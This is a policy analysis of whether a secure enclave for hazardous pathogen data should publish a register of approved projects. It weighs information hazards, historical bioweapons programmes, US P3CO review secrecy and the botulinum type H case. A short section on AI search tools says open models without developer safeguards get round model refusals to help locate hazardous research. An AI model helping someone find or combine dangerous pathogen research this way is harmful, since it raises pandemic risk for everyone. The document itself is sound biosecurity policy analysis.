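| UK Biobank participants' hospital data appeared on the open internet | The *Guardian*, March 2026 | Approved projects, but not what researchers later posted |
| UK Biobank data appeared for sale in China | An anonymous researcher, April 2026 | Approved projects at named hospitals |

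A public list can do little about someone who breaks the rules on purpose, as the sale in China shows. UK Biobank found three listings that seemed to offer participants' data. In two cases, the hospital involved reported that someone outside the registered research team had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. A list of every authorised user would not have included either person. A public job log might have shown the activity, but under the colleague's name.

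UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings too. After the tip-off, its analysts traced samples of the data back to projects by comparing them with internal records of what each project had received. The remaining listing is still unexplained, because a screenshot in it matched one project while a dataset linked to the seller matched another. UK Biobank cautions that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and could do little to verify them.

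Some data uses also bypass a national register. The Royal Free Hospital in London let Google DeepMind copy 1.6 million people's hospital records without informing the patients, in a deal later found to be unlawful. Finding a breach doesn't guarantee a penalty either. medConfidential reports that NHS Digital's audits uncovered several major breaches of contract, but that no recipient received a lasting sanction.

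Registers may prevent some misuse by deterring applications, since a company that expects campaigners to read its entry might not apply. Laverty and colleagues describe this hope, but they also cite research suggesting that organisations hide more when they expect exposure, and that publishing a practice can make it seem acceptable. It is hard to tell whether deterrence outweighs these effects for health registers, because a company that doesn't apply leaves no entry to count.

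### Who is owed disclosure

Health registers make data holders accountable first to the people whose data are used. Partridge wrote that the HSCIC guards patients' data and that "it is their trust that we must earn." Karrar and colleagues similarly argue that the public has a right to know how, why and by whom their data are used. These people can also act on what they learn. NHS patients can opt out of some uses, and UK Biobank participants can withdraw at any time and have their data and samples deleted.

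Hazardous pathogen data have no such donors, so the public's claim to disclosure has to rest on the risk everyone shares. People who object to a project cannot opt out of that risk, except by persuading someone with the authority to stop the project.

Critics of transparency, whose work Laverty and colleagues review, warn that it can leave people to find and interpret complex information that they have no power to act on. This weakens the case for publishing every detail. If a regulator is the only body that can stop a dangerous project, the enclave might reasonably give the regulator the full entry and tell the public how the regulator reaches its decisions. Most people at risk would want to know that someone competent and independent had weighed the danger, but few would need to know which property of which virus family the researchers were studying.

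The history of health registers is a reason not to leave everything to official overseers, though. In January 2014, before the worst of the outcry, the HSCIC's board asked for a quarterly report on data releases. But it ordered the full review only after public concern and criticism from MPs, and Partridge thought the lapse over the nine unauthorised studies might otherwise have gone undiscovered. UK Biobank knew which insurance firms it had approved, and changed its policy 14 months after the *Observer* published the story. In both cases, the organisation already held the records it needed and took stronger action after outsiders objected.

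A national regulator would also answer to only some of the people at risk. A project in a British enclave could start a pandemic that killed people in countries that had no say in approving the project. People in those countries could read a public register, but they could not question a British regulator or vote out the ministers responsible for it. If an enclave gave full details only to its own government, people abroad would depend on that government to share the details with other countries or an international body.

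## How could a register entry help someone do harm, and how much would it add to what is already public?

A register entry for a hazardous project would rarely contain enough to help anyone make a dangerous virus, but a reader could still learn which research to copy or where to steal it. Much of this information is already public in grant listings and scientific papers. An enclave's register would mainly add a sign that experts consider particular data dangerous. This would probably be most useful to people who have laboratory training but don't know the field, and nobody knows how many of them wish to do harm.

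### Five routes from an entry to harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards an idea or fact, even one already public. With a few additions, these types separate five ways a register entry could help someone do harm.

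An entry could draw an adversary's attention to a promising line of work. Bostrom argues that an adversary faces "a vast search task" because there are countless ways to do harm. An entry titled "A model to predict property P in virus family F" would shorten the search, even if every fact about P were already in print.

An entry could also tell readers which data are dangerous. If an enclave lists a project as using BDL-4 data, readers learn that experts put those data in the most hazardous class. Bostrom has no separate type of information hazard for this, but he makes the similar point that the better defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. Approval may also suggest that a project is feasible, and Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can help others succeed at it.

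Register entries that are harmless on their own could reveal something hazardous when someone collects them in one place. This is called aggregation risk. A searchable register of 50 projects, for example, might show which virus families attract the most sensitive work and which laboratories do most of it. The closest of Bostrom's types of information hazard is the information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system works as its designers intended but helps someone do harm. One of his examples is a government database of citizens that a worse government later inherits.

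Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) explain in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that many harms require several pieces of information, and that one piece is less hazardous while the others remain unknown. A register's fiftieth entry could therefore be riskier than its first, although an official who reviewed it alone might see nothing unusual.

Code and technical summaries could show readers how to do the work, which is a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. In an online guide to information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish similarly separate ideas from the details needed to carry them out, since someone may have had an idea for years without knowing how to proceed. Lewis and colleagues think the most hazardous piece of information is the one that is hardest to discover. They add that this piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench, which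 no register would contain.

Finally, names and places could make people and laboratories targets. Bostrom uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for cases where a person's knowledge makes them a target or an object of dislike. A thief could learn from an entry where the data are and whom to bribe or threaten, and an opponent of the research could learn whom to harass.

Crawford and colleagues also distinguish malicious people from careless ones. A well-meaning laboratory might read about an approved project and try to repeat it outside the enclave with whatever data it could find. They cite a real case in which people ignored an official decision. New Zealand's government refused to approve a rabbit virus for pest control, but the virus began to spread there in 1997. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it on purpose.

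### An invented entry, field by field

The table expands the invented Northfield University entry to include most of the fields that health registers use and a few that an enclave might add. Each rating is a rough judgement of how much the field would add to the risk by that route.

| Field | Invented content | Attention | Danger signal | Aggregation | Method | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
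| Organisation | Northfield University | None | None | Medium | None | High |
| Lead researcher | Dr R. Hale | None | None | High | None | High |
| Title | A model to predict property P in virus family F | High | Low | High | Low | None |
| Lay summary | We will train a model to recognise which viruses in family F could gain property P, which would make outbreaks harder to control | Medium | Medium | Low | None | None |
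| Public benefit | Vaccine makers could prepare earlier | Low | None | None | None | None |
| Technical summary | Design of the model, measurements used to train it, tests of accuracy | Medium | Low | Medium | High | None |
| Datasets | Dataset D: measurements of property P | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Data level | BDL-4 | Medium | High | High | None | Medium |
| Access type | Enclave | None | Low | None | None | None |
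| Approval date | 3 March | None | None | Low | None | None |
| Code | Link to the training code | Low | None | Low | High | None |
| Job log | 212 runs by Dr Hale, 9 failed | Low | None | Medium | Medium | Medium |

A project's title and its data level are much more hazardous together than apart. A reader who sees only "BDL-4" learns only that the enclave holds the kind of data it was built for, and the title alone looks like thousands of other grant titles. A reader who sees both learns that experts rank data on property P in family F among the most hazardous there are.

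Leaving out the level would only partly hide how dangerous a project's data is. Every project on the register would use data from the top two levels, so readers would still know that the level was 3 or 4.

The signal is less precise than it looks, though, because the levels rank data, not projects. A team designing a vaccine might need BDL-4 data for a project that would be hard to misuse, so someone who used the register to find dangerous research would sometimes pick the wrong project. An enclave should also refuse the most dangerous proposals, which would then never appear in the register.

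Naming the researcher could undo much of the protection that a vague title gives, because it lets a reader connect the entry to everything else the researcher has published. If the enclave changed the title to "A study of virus behaviour", anyone could still look up Dr Hale's last ten papers and guess which property and which virus family the project was about.

Only the technical summary and the code rate high for method. The job log rates medium because it would show which approaches Dr Hale kept running and which failed, and because its labels could reveal property P, as OpenSAFELY's labels revealed drug names.

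These ratings may also become outdated. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by likely future technology as well as today's, because a technique that is expensive now may soon be cheap. Registers keep entries for years, so an enclave would have to guess how useful a technical summary might be ten years later. Deleting the summary would not remove copies that other people had already made.

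### Whether public concern has taught adversaries

Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of public statements against biological weapons that may have encouraged someone to develop them. The statements contained little or no technical information, so any encouragement came from drawing attention to the weapons and signalling that they were dangerous.

Their first example is Japan, which they write learned from the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and so was inspired to start its own programme. The treaty text could hardly have taught anyone a method. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes it as barely one page long and notes that it didn't itself stop countries from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons.

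The evidence for this motive is thin. It concerns one army doctor, Ishii Shiro, who led the programme. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, Tsuneishi (2005), a leading specialist, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the protocol first convinced Ishii of the need for biological weapons. Ishii also spent two years studying research facilities in Europe and America before the army set up his laboratory in 1932, so the treaty was not his only source of ideas.

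Lewis and colleagues cite Carus (2017), *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, for the claim. Carus stresses in the abstract how little open evidence there is about such secret programmes in general, so the Japanese case is best treated as a plausible story about one influential officer.

The evidence on al-Qaeda is better because it includes one of the group's own messages. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan, a journalist in Kabul bought two computers that had reportedly come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, they held an April 1999 message to the military chief from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", by warning again and again how easy they were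 to make.

The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that the enemy in question was William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and warned that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Al-Qaeda started its programme in May 1999, with a budget of a few thousand dollars.

Others explain al-Qaeda's interest differently. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* relies on a manuscript by a man who claimed to have sat on al-Qaeda's council. In that account, the leaders wanted to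 deter the United States and looked for nuclear weapons first.

Most of these explanations are compatible with al-Zawahiri's message. Ambition and deterrence might explain why al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction at all, and American warnings might explain why it turned to biological ones. But the message is a single remark, and al-Zawahiri had just read a book on the subject and seems to have been arguing for the programme. This evidence is too weak to support Lewis and colleagues' claim that US concern "prompted" al-Qaeda to begin.

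Al-Qaeda's programme also failed. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, judges its work "incompetent in the extreme" and reports that the group never obtained a usable strain. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first estimated, but nobody has shown that it produced a weapon. The American warnings may have influenced what al-Qaeda attempted without giving it the ability to succeed.

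Leitenberg thinks that officials have greatly exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism, but also that constant predictions of an attack make one more likely, because terrorists learn from them why biological weapons would be useful. Even someone who doubts that terrorists are capable of much can therefore see a reason for officials to be careful about what they publicize.

Al-Qaeda's programme also shows why a group might use a register to find people to recruit. Al-Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and a later message urged a search for qualified people in educational institutions. An entry naming Dr Hale would clearly interest such a group. However, some of al-Qaeda's recruiting seems to have gone through personal contacts. After the invasion, for example, the scientist running the programme approached a colleague's relative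 at an Indonesian institute, who refused to help. A list of names might have given the group more people to approach without making them willing to help.

### Horsepox and the effect of publicity

A treaty or a television appearance reaches far more people than a register entry, which may have hardly any readers. But journalists can bring specialist information to a large audience. Esvelt (2018) argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that this happened when a research team assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from scratch.

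The horsepox assembly was physically harmless, and it would not have surprised specialists, because other teams had already assembled much larger genomes. Esvelt argues that most people would not have connected that earlier work with dangerous viruses. News articles about horsepox explained the connection in detail. If he is right, publicity can make a fact more dangerous even when experts have known it for years, because it informs people who did not know the fact and explains why it matters.

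Esvelt offers no evidence that anyone with bad intentions read the articles. Esvelt argues that more people now knew what was possible, but doesn't show how many of them would ever act on it. Esvelt applies this argument by deliberately omitting citations from a passage about hazardous information that is already online. Each new link may do almost no harm, but together they make the details easier to find.

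Like those news articles, a lay summary is meant to explain specialist work to people outside the field. The invented summary does this when it adds that property P would make outbreaks harder to control, which a virologist would already know but another reader might not.

Publicity has also led to some of registers' best results, such as the *Observer*'s story about insurers, but an enclave could not easily get that scrutiny without drawing some attention to hazards. A newspaper that investigated the Northfield project in the same way might expose a bad decision by the enclave and, in doing so, tell a very large audience that property P is dangerous.

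For gene drives, which spread engineered changes through wild populations, Esvelt favours publishing plans in advance, because the work would alter shared ecosystems and people deserve a say. For the assembly of viruses that can infect mammals, Esvelt suggests confidential expert review before the experiment, since the plans might themselves be hazardous. Most enclave projects would be closer to the virus work. But a pandemic would also affect everyone, so the argument that people deserve a say applies to virus work too.

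### The objection that it is already public

The strongest objection to these concerns is that people can already find out who studies dangerous viruses. Grant databases commonly list each project's title, summary, investigator and institution. Scientific papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) describe methods in far more detail than a register would. Patents have to explain an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. University websites and public maps show where many high-containment laboratories are.

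Al-Qaeda's experience in 1999, when it had no register to help it, supports the objection. Al-Zawahiri compiled a reading list from a published book, including articles in *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A microbiologist working for the group reported visiting a high-containment laboratory in Europe and learning about a scientific conference on biological agents.

Lewis and colleagues consider information highly hazardous only if it gives someone a significant capacity to cause harm "over what is already widely available". The comparison below applies this test to an enclave's register.

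| Source | Shows who studies what | Shows method | Usual timing | Shows that experts think it dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant databases | Yes, for the funders they cover | Briefly | Before results | Rarely |
| Papers and preprints | Yes | In detail | After results | Sometimes |
| Patents | Yes | In detail | After the invention | Rarely |
| Laboratory websites and maps | In part | No | Any time | Only through the laboratory's safety level |
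| Full enclave register | Yes | Only in technical summaries and code | Before results | Yes, for particular data |

Even the information in the last column is partly public already. Governments publish lists of dangerous pathogens, and Lewis and colleagues describe a US policy that named seven kinds of experiment of concern. The BDL proposal explains in general terms which traits belong at which level. A reader of the register would also learn how experts had applied those rules to a particular property in a particular family.

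A register entry would usually add more new information about a company's work than about a university's. A company that pays for its own research may not appear in a grant database and may never publish a paper. The entry could therefore be the first public sign that the company was working on property P.

### Skilled states and unskilled individuals

How much an entry adds also depends on who reads it. A state with an intelligence service and trained virologists would gain little from most entries. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered hazards may be safe to share widely if the only likely adversaries are few and highly sophisticated, because those adversaries probably know them already or will soon find them.

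A register entry might still reveal an unpublished company project that a state didn't know about, or that Northfield held a dataset worth stealing. A state might also see a long list of BDL-4 projects in a rival country as a sign that the rival took biological weapons seriously, much as Ishii is said to have read the Geneva Protocol. But a rival that published nothing might arouse the same suspicion.

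Someone with no scientific training could learn much more from the same entry but would be much less able to use it. Lewis and colleagues point out that information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in those of a potential bioterrorist, who may lack money, equipment or practical skill. But they warn that publicising even an obvious idea can be risky when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, because many of them would never have thought of it.

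How much a register entry would help someone do harm depends on what is holding them back. It could help a lot if they don't know what to try, but would hardly help if they can't do the laboratory work. Al-Qaeda had a reading list and a budget but still failed for lack of expertise and materials. This suggests that a better list of ideas would make little difference to most terrorists.

Some people do have the skills for a biological attack. In 2008, the FBI named a US Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for 20 years as the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Leitenberg argues that this completely changed the understanding of where the main risk of bioterrorism lay. But such a person would have learned almost nothing from a register, because an insider already knows the field and the laboratory.

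The added risk therefore probably comes mostly from people between these extremes, such as someone with a microbiology degree who has worked in an unrelated area, or a terrorist group that has recruited one such person and has to decide what to attempt. They could act on some of what they read, but would not know which research topics experts found most worrying.

This middle group may grow. Lewis and colleagues note that information can substitute for other resources a malicious person lacks. If AI models give good laboratory advice to people with modest training, more of them will be able to act on an idea, so it will matter more who can find it. An enclave that considers only what terrorists have managed in the past could underestimate the hazard of its register.

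### What an entry would still add

Defenders of secrecy have three replies to the objection that everything is already public. One is that a register lists a project before its results appear. Papers and patents come later, but grant databases also list projects in advance, so a register gives early notice mainly of work that has no public grant. Early notice would help a thief more than an imitator, because it reveals that valuable data are in the enclave now, while a project without results offers little to copy.

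The danger rating is a stronger reason to think that a register would add to what is already public. Grant summaries usually describe the benefits that researchers hope for, and rarely mention that the data could help someone start a pandemic. A full enclave register would give readers an expert panel's judgment of which projects are hazardous, which readers of a grant database have to work out for themselves.

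The third reply is that a register saves effort even if it contains nothing new. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 5,000 papers on a group of viruses and experts would place the data behind 25 of them at BDL-4. A novice choosing papers at random would find, on average, one of the 25 in every 200. A virologist might narrow the 5,000 to 100 likely candidates, one in four of which would have BDL-4 data. If all 25 studies had entries on a register, either reader could go straight to them, which would cut the novice's reading by a factor of 200 and the virologist's by a factor of four.

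The novice saves far more effort but is less able to use what they find. The example also assumes that the register covers all the hazardous work. A new enclave might list only two or three of the 25, along with several harmless vaccine projects, and its register would save a reader much less effort. The saving would grow as the enclave became the normal place to do such research, which is what its supporters want.

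### How AI search tools change the comparison

AI tools can now search thousands of public documents and sort them for someone who knows little about the subject. This weakens the argument that the register saves effort. If a novice can ask a tool to read all 5,000 papers and pick out the 100 most likely candidates, the novice starts roughly where the virologist did. The register then narrows the search by a factor of four instead of 200.

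Some AI developers train their models to refuse requests like this one, which would preserve part of the saving. A model might more readily agree to summarise an official public register, because that request looks more innocent. People can also run open models without the developer's safeguards, so refusals offer limited protection against someone persistent.

AI tools make it easier to combine register entries with other public information. A person would need days to compare 50 vague entries with the researchers' papers, grants and conference talks, but an AI tool could do much of this in one session. It could use Dr Hale's name to guess the property, the approval date to find a matching grant, and the job log to estimate how the work was going. An enclave would have to judge each entry by what a reader could infer from it with such a tool, which may be much more than the entry contains.

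The danger rating would be harder to work out using AI tools. A model could estimate which public papers a panel would place at BDL-4, but its user wouldn't know how often the estimates were right. If the register published ratings, the user could check the estimates against them. A few dozen rated entries might therefore help someone find hazardous work that was never in the enclave or on the register.

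AI search makes public information easier to find, so there is less benefit in hiding facts that are available elsewhere, such as the existence of a university's virus laboratory. Protecting information that only the enclave holds becomes more important, including the ratings and the links between a named person and a particular dataset.

### The lack of measurements

None of these works measures how much a register would increase the risk of harm. Bostrom lists the kinds of hazard and explicitly doesn't try to determine how common or serious they are. Lewis and colleagues reason from a handful of cases, and Esvelt from one. The ratings in the table above are also judgements, and a panel of virologists and security officials might change many of them.

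Direct evidence would be hard to collect. No enclave is known to exist, so there is no register to study. Leitenberg counts only four significant attempts by non-state groups or individuals to develop or use biological agents, and investigators seldom learn what such people had read. Al-Zawahiri's message is known only because a journalist happened to buy the computers that held it.

An experiment could measure part of the effect. Researchers could ask people with some laboratory training to identify the most hazardous work in a field using ordinary public sources and AI search tools, and give half of them a mock register as well. A panel of experts could then score the answers. Comparing the two groups would show how much the register reduced effort and error, though not whether anyone would go on to cause harm. The researchers would have to keep the answers secret, because a good set would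 itself help someone find the most hazardous work.

Without such measurements, an enclave would have to decide under uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it can do more damage than overestimating it. That supports leaving a field out of an entry when it is unclear whether the field is hazardous. It doesn't settle whether the enclave should publish a register at all, because secrecy can also backfire.

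## What goes wrong when approvals are kept secret?

Secrecy kept outsiders from judging a US panel that cleared experiments on dangerous flu viruses. It also kept most laboratories from checking a report of a new toxin, and later work contradicted that report. Secret approvals can leave applicants guessing at what reviewers want, and a gap in a mostly public list can show readers that something is being hidden. A public register would have fixed only some of these problems. Several came from weak or slow review, or from one laboratory holding all the evidence, and a second group of experts with full access could have handled those privately.

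### Two approvals that nobody announced

In 2014, the US government paused funding for some experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The framework covers "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are pathogens that could spread widely and cause serious illness in people, and that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent.

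The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). A funding agency such as NIH first decides whether a proposal it wants to fund is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. If so, it sends the proposal to a multidisciplinary HHS panel. According to GAO, the panel weighs the risks against the benefits, looks for a safer way to answer the same question, and considers whether the laboratory can do the work safely. It then makes a recommendation, but the agency does not have to follow it.

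White House guidance from January 2017 asked agencies to be as transparent as possible about the projects they funded this way. But HHS did not announce its first approvals. The public learned of them in early 2019, when the journal *Science* reported that the panel had cleared two avian influenza projects. The projects were at the laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands whose work had started the controversy over such research in 2011.

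The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby responded in the *Washington Post* under the headline "The U.S. is funding dangerous experiments it doesn't want you to know about", as given in KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent*. Science's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments* reports that HHS and NIH soon publicised the two projects but kept the risk reviews private.

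NIH's director, Francis Collins, defended the arrangement in a statement that March (NIH, 2019). He pointed out that the government had developed the framework in public and that anyone could look up a project in NIH's online database once it was funded. He said the reviews were kept confidential to be fair to applicants and to let reviewers criticise proposals candidly. He did not argue that publishing them would create an information hazard by helping someone do harm.

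### What the critics and advisers wanted published

Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked HHS to name the reviewers, as NIH already does for its ordinary grant panels, and to publish its assessment of risks and benefits, along with any dissenting views, before funding an experiment. They accept that this is far more than the public learns about other grants. But they think public safety should outweigh researchers' interest in confidentiality, because a poor funding decision here could start a pandemic rather than just waste an opportunity, as it would with an ordinary grant.

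The proposal would let HHS omit details that might help a scientific competitor, as long as HHS could still explain its decision, but it includes no similar exception for parts of the risk assessment that might help an attacker. An official estimate of how far a modified virus could spread would signal danger much more clearly than the "BDL-4" in the invented Northfield entry, so an enclave could not safely adopt the proposal as it stands.

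In September 2021, the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to the health secretary that nobody had yet disclosed the reviewers' names. According to the letter, Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that had referred the projects, had said in July that he would share them, and Collins was also willing to.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts that advises the government, wanted less disclosure than the critics did. NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2022) said that the panel seemed to have the right expertise. It also said that privacy protected personal and commercial information and let panel members discuss national security openly. The draft suggested that the government consider publishing a summary of the main reasons for its decisions.

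By January 2023, the suggestion had become a recommendation. NSABB (2023) called for more transparency in federal and local reviews, including a summary of what determined each funding decision, to give the public grounds to trust the process. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that Inglesby welcomed this but asked for a better explanation of how reviewers should conduct and record their work. The board endorsed the draft with minor changes, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*.

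GAO reached a less favourable view that same month. It found that so little was known about the panel's membership that nobody could tell whether it had all the expertise it needed, according to a passage quoted in The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. NSABB's working groups had heard from federal officials who ran the reviews, but everyone else had to rely on what they were told.

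HHS had still not acted on GAO's request for more public information by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Officials at two HHS agencies told GAO they would support publishing totals, such as the number of proposals turned down because of risk. Officials at another said they didn't publish such information because nobody required them to. Lipsitch also told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that "the transparency is far from transparent" under the successor policy of May 2024.

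A register would have prevented the surprise of 2019 and perhaps some of the suspicion that followed. It would not have met the critics' main demand, because a register entry shows what a panel approved but not why. There is no evidence that the panel got these two decisions wrong, so private review may have been enough for a sound result. But Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted most reviewers to come from outside the funding agency and its sister agencies, and the public could not check how independent the panel was while HHS withheld the names.

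### Four reviews and an unknown number of missed ones

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which coordinates the panel for HHS, now publishes a short summary of every project the panel has reviewed. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four projects.

| Year referred | Subject | Outcome, according to ASPR | Public project record? |
|---|---|---|---|
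| 2018 | Avian influenza | Acceptable with changes; funded | Yes |
| 2018 | Avian influenza | Acceptable with changes; funded | Yes |
| 2019 | Influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable; the rest funded | Yes |
| 2024 | Not given | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable; nothing funded | No |

ASPR and GAO give conflicting accounts of the 2019 project. According to ASPR, the panel found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. In 2023, GAO reported that the panel had found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH then funded a revised version that avoided enhanced pathogens. The panel stopped some risky work if ASPR is right, but if GAO is right, NIH was more cautious than the panel meant to check it. The public cannot tell which account is correct without seeing the review, so some disclosure would have helped here in a way that better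 private review could not.

The panel also sees only the proposals that agencies send it. GAO found that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret it differently and HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should. For comparison, NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by a separate policy on dual-use research. Most of those may have been far from meeting the P3CO definition, but nobody outside government could check.

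An enclave could have the same problem. If someone wrongly placed a dataset at BDL-2, just below the level where projects need approval, work on it would never appear in a register of approvals. To find the mistake, someone would have to examine how the enclave or the data's producer assigned the levels.

### A private review that relied on the applicant

Decisions about which projects need closer review can go wrong, as a 2016 case from before P3CO shows. An informal NIH committee decided which projects fell under the funding pause, and the campaign group U.S. Right to Know sued NIH for records and obtained the committee's emails. The group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how the committee handled a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to test hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

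EcoHealth told NIH that the hybrids were unlikely to be more harmful than the original viruses and promised to stop if they proved to be. The programme officer forwarded these assurances to more than a dozen colleagues and asked if they had concerns. Several replied in a line or two that they had none. NIH then sent EcoHealth a letter confirming that the pause did not apply.

One member asked only after this whether the Wuhan laboratory needed separate approval for its safety standards. Another thought he might have to consult the federal programme that regulates the most dangerous pathogens, because the hybrids included a gene from a virus on its list. He then decided that a single gene "should be OK", and the committee let the work go ahead without consulting the programme.

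EcoHealth later reported that one of the hybrids was far more infectious than the original virus in mice carrying human genes. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had failed to stop and report the work immediately. These viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. U.S. Right to Know is a critic of the agency, but it quotes the emails at length, and they show that the committee relied heavily on what the applicant told it.

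A public register would probably have missed the problem. The project's title, "Understanding the risk of bat coronavirus emergence", doesn't mention hybrids, and the details that mattered were in a progress report and a letter. A reviewer who was independent of the funding institute and had time to check the applicant's claims would have had a much better chance of catching it.

However, the committee's review was itself private, and anyone told in 2016 that experts had considered the proposal might have been reassured. The emails became public about nine years later, and only because of a lawsuit. Private review works only if the reviewers do it properly, which is a good reason to let an independent inspector read the files.

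### A toxin that few laboratories could test

Secrecy can also protect a mistaken claim of danger. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, later called type H. They wrote that its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. To avoid helping anyone make it, they asked to publish without putting the sequence in a public database. The journal agreed because no antitoxin had yet been developed.

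Lewis and colleagues argue that this decision may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce, because it severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium that makes the toxin, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins.

Withholding the sequence was still reasonable given what the researchers believed. If they had been right, publishing it could have given someone a recipe for a poison with no treatment. But anyone looking for a dangerous toxin could read the claim that this one resisted every antitoxin, and most of the scientists who might have corrected that claim could not examine the evidence needed to test it.

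Lewis and colleagues also quote a later commentary arguing that it is unethical to hold back competing researchers for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". They do not show that this happened with type H. But outsiders cannot easily rule out such motives when one group holds the only evidence and can give security as the reason for not sharing it.

The researchers had published two papers about the toxin, so nobody needed a register to find out who was working on it. Other scientists needed access to the sequence. A second laboratory could have checked it in confidence and reported only whether it supported the claim. An enclave should be good at arranging this, as long as it gives access to people outside the team that produced the data.

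The same mistake could affect the enclave's own danger ratings. Suppose Northfield reports that viruses in family F can gain property P easily, and the enclave rates the data BDL-4 because of that report. The rating restricts who can see the data, so if Northfield was wrong, the error would be harder to discover. If the enclave also published the rating, it would publicize a danger that might not exist while keeping out the people best able to correct the error.

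How much access to allow depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Lewis and colleagues think type H was more plausibly a weapon of terror than a cause of global catastrophe, so the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks. They would want stronger reasons to disclose work that could help someone start a smallpox pandemic. Much of what an enclave would hold is closer to the smallpox case, which is a reason to have a few approved laboratories check it rather than release it generally.

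### A refusal that took more than two years

Private review can harm applicants as well as the public. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), an anonymous scientist describes applying to NIH in February 2022 to study why certain mutations, already found in nature, made the COVID-19 virus better at spreading. NIH's expert reviewers thought the work worth funding but said it first had to go through P3CO. The scientist's team argued that this was unnecessary because its weakened version of the virus could not compete with circulating strains, but NIH overruled it.

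The P3CO panel asked for many safety documents but provided no template. "We had to craft what we thought they wanted," the scientist told Undark. After hundreds of hours of work, the team submitted its material in January 2024. The panel turned the proposal down in July, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

This account comes from one side, and the team may have caused some of the delay. HHS did not answer the scientist's specific complaints and said only that the process weighs potential benefits against risks. Undark showed a description of the proposal to Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served on NSABB. Imperiale could not tell without more information whether the research was of concern, but he thought the review had taken too long.

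Other researchers had trouble finding out why their work had stopped. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, had all his laboratory research on seasonal flu put on hold. He told Undark that he was not proposing to make a new virus and could only suspect that reviewers had misunderstood the work. In its 2022 draft, NSABB warned that unclear guidance could deter scientists from important research, or even from specialising in certain pathogens.

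A register of approvals would not have helped the anonymous scientist much, because the proposal was never approved. It might help future applicants by showing them what kind of work had been approved, though a vague entry would be a poor precedent. Applicants mostly need clear criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. An enclave can provide all of these in private, and the BDL proposal already includes deadlines and appeals.

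Treating applicants poorly could also weaken an enclave's security. A researcher who gives up on a slow, unexplained process might do similar work with open data or in a country with looser rules. The scientist in Undark's article pointed out that the American rules "aren't everywhere".

### What a gap can reveal

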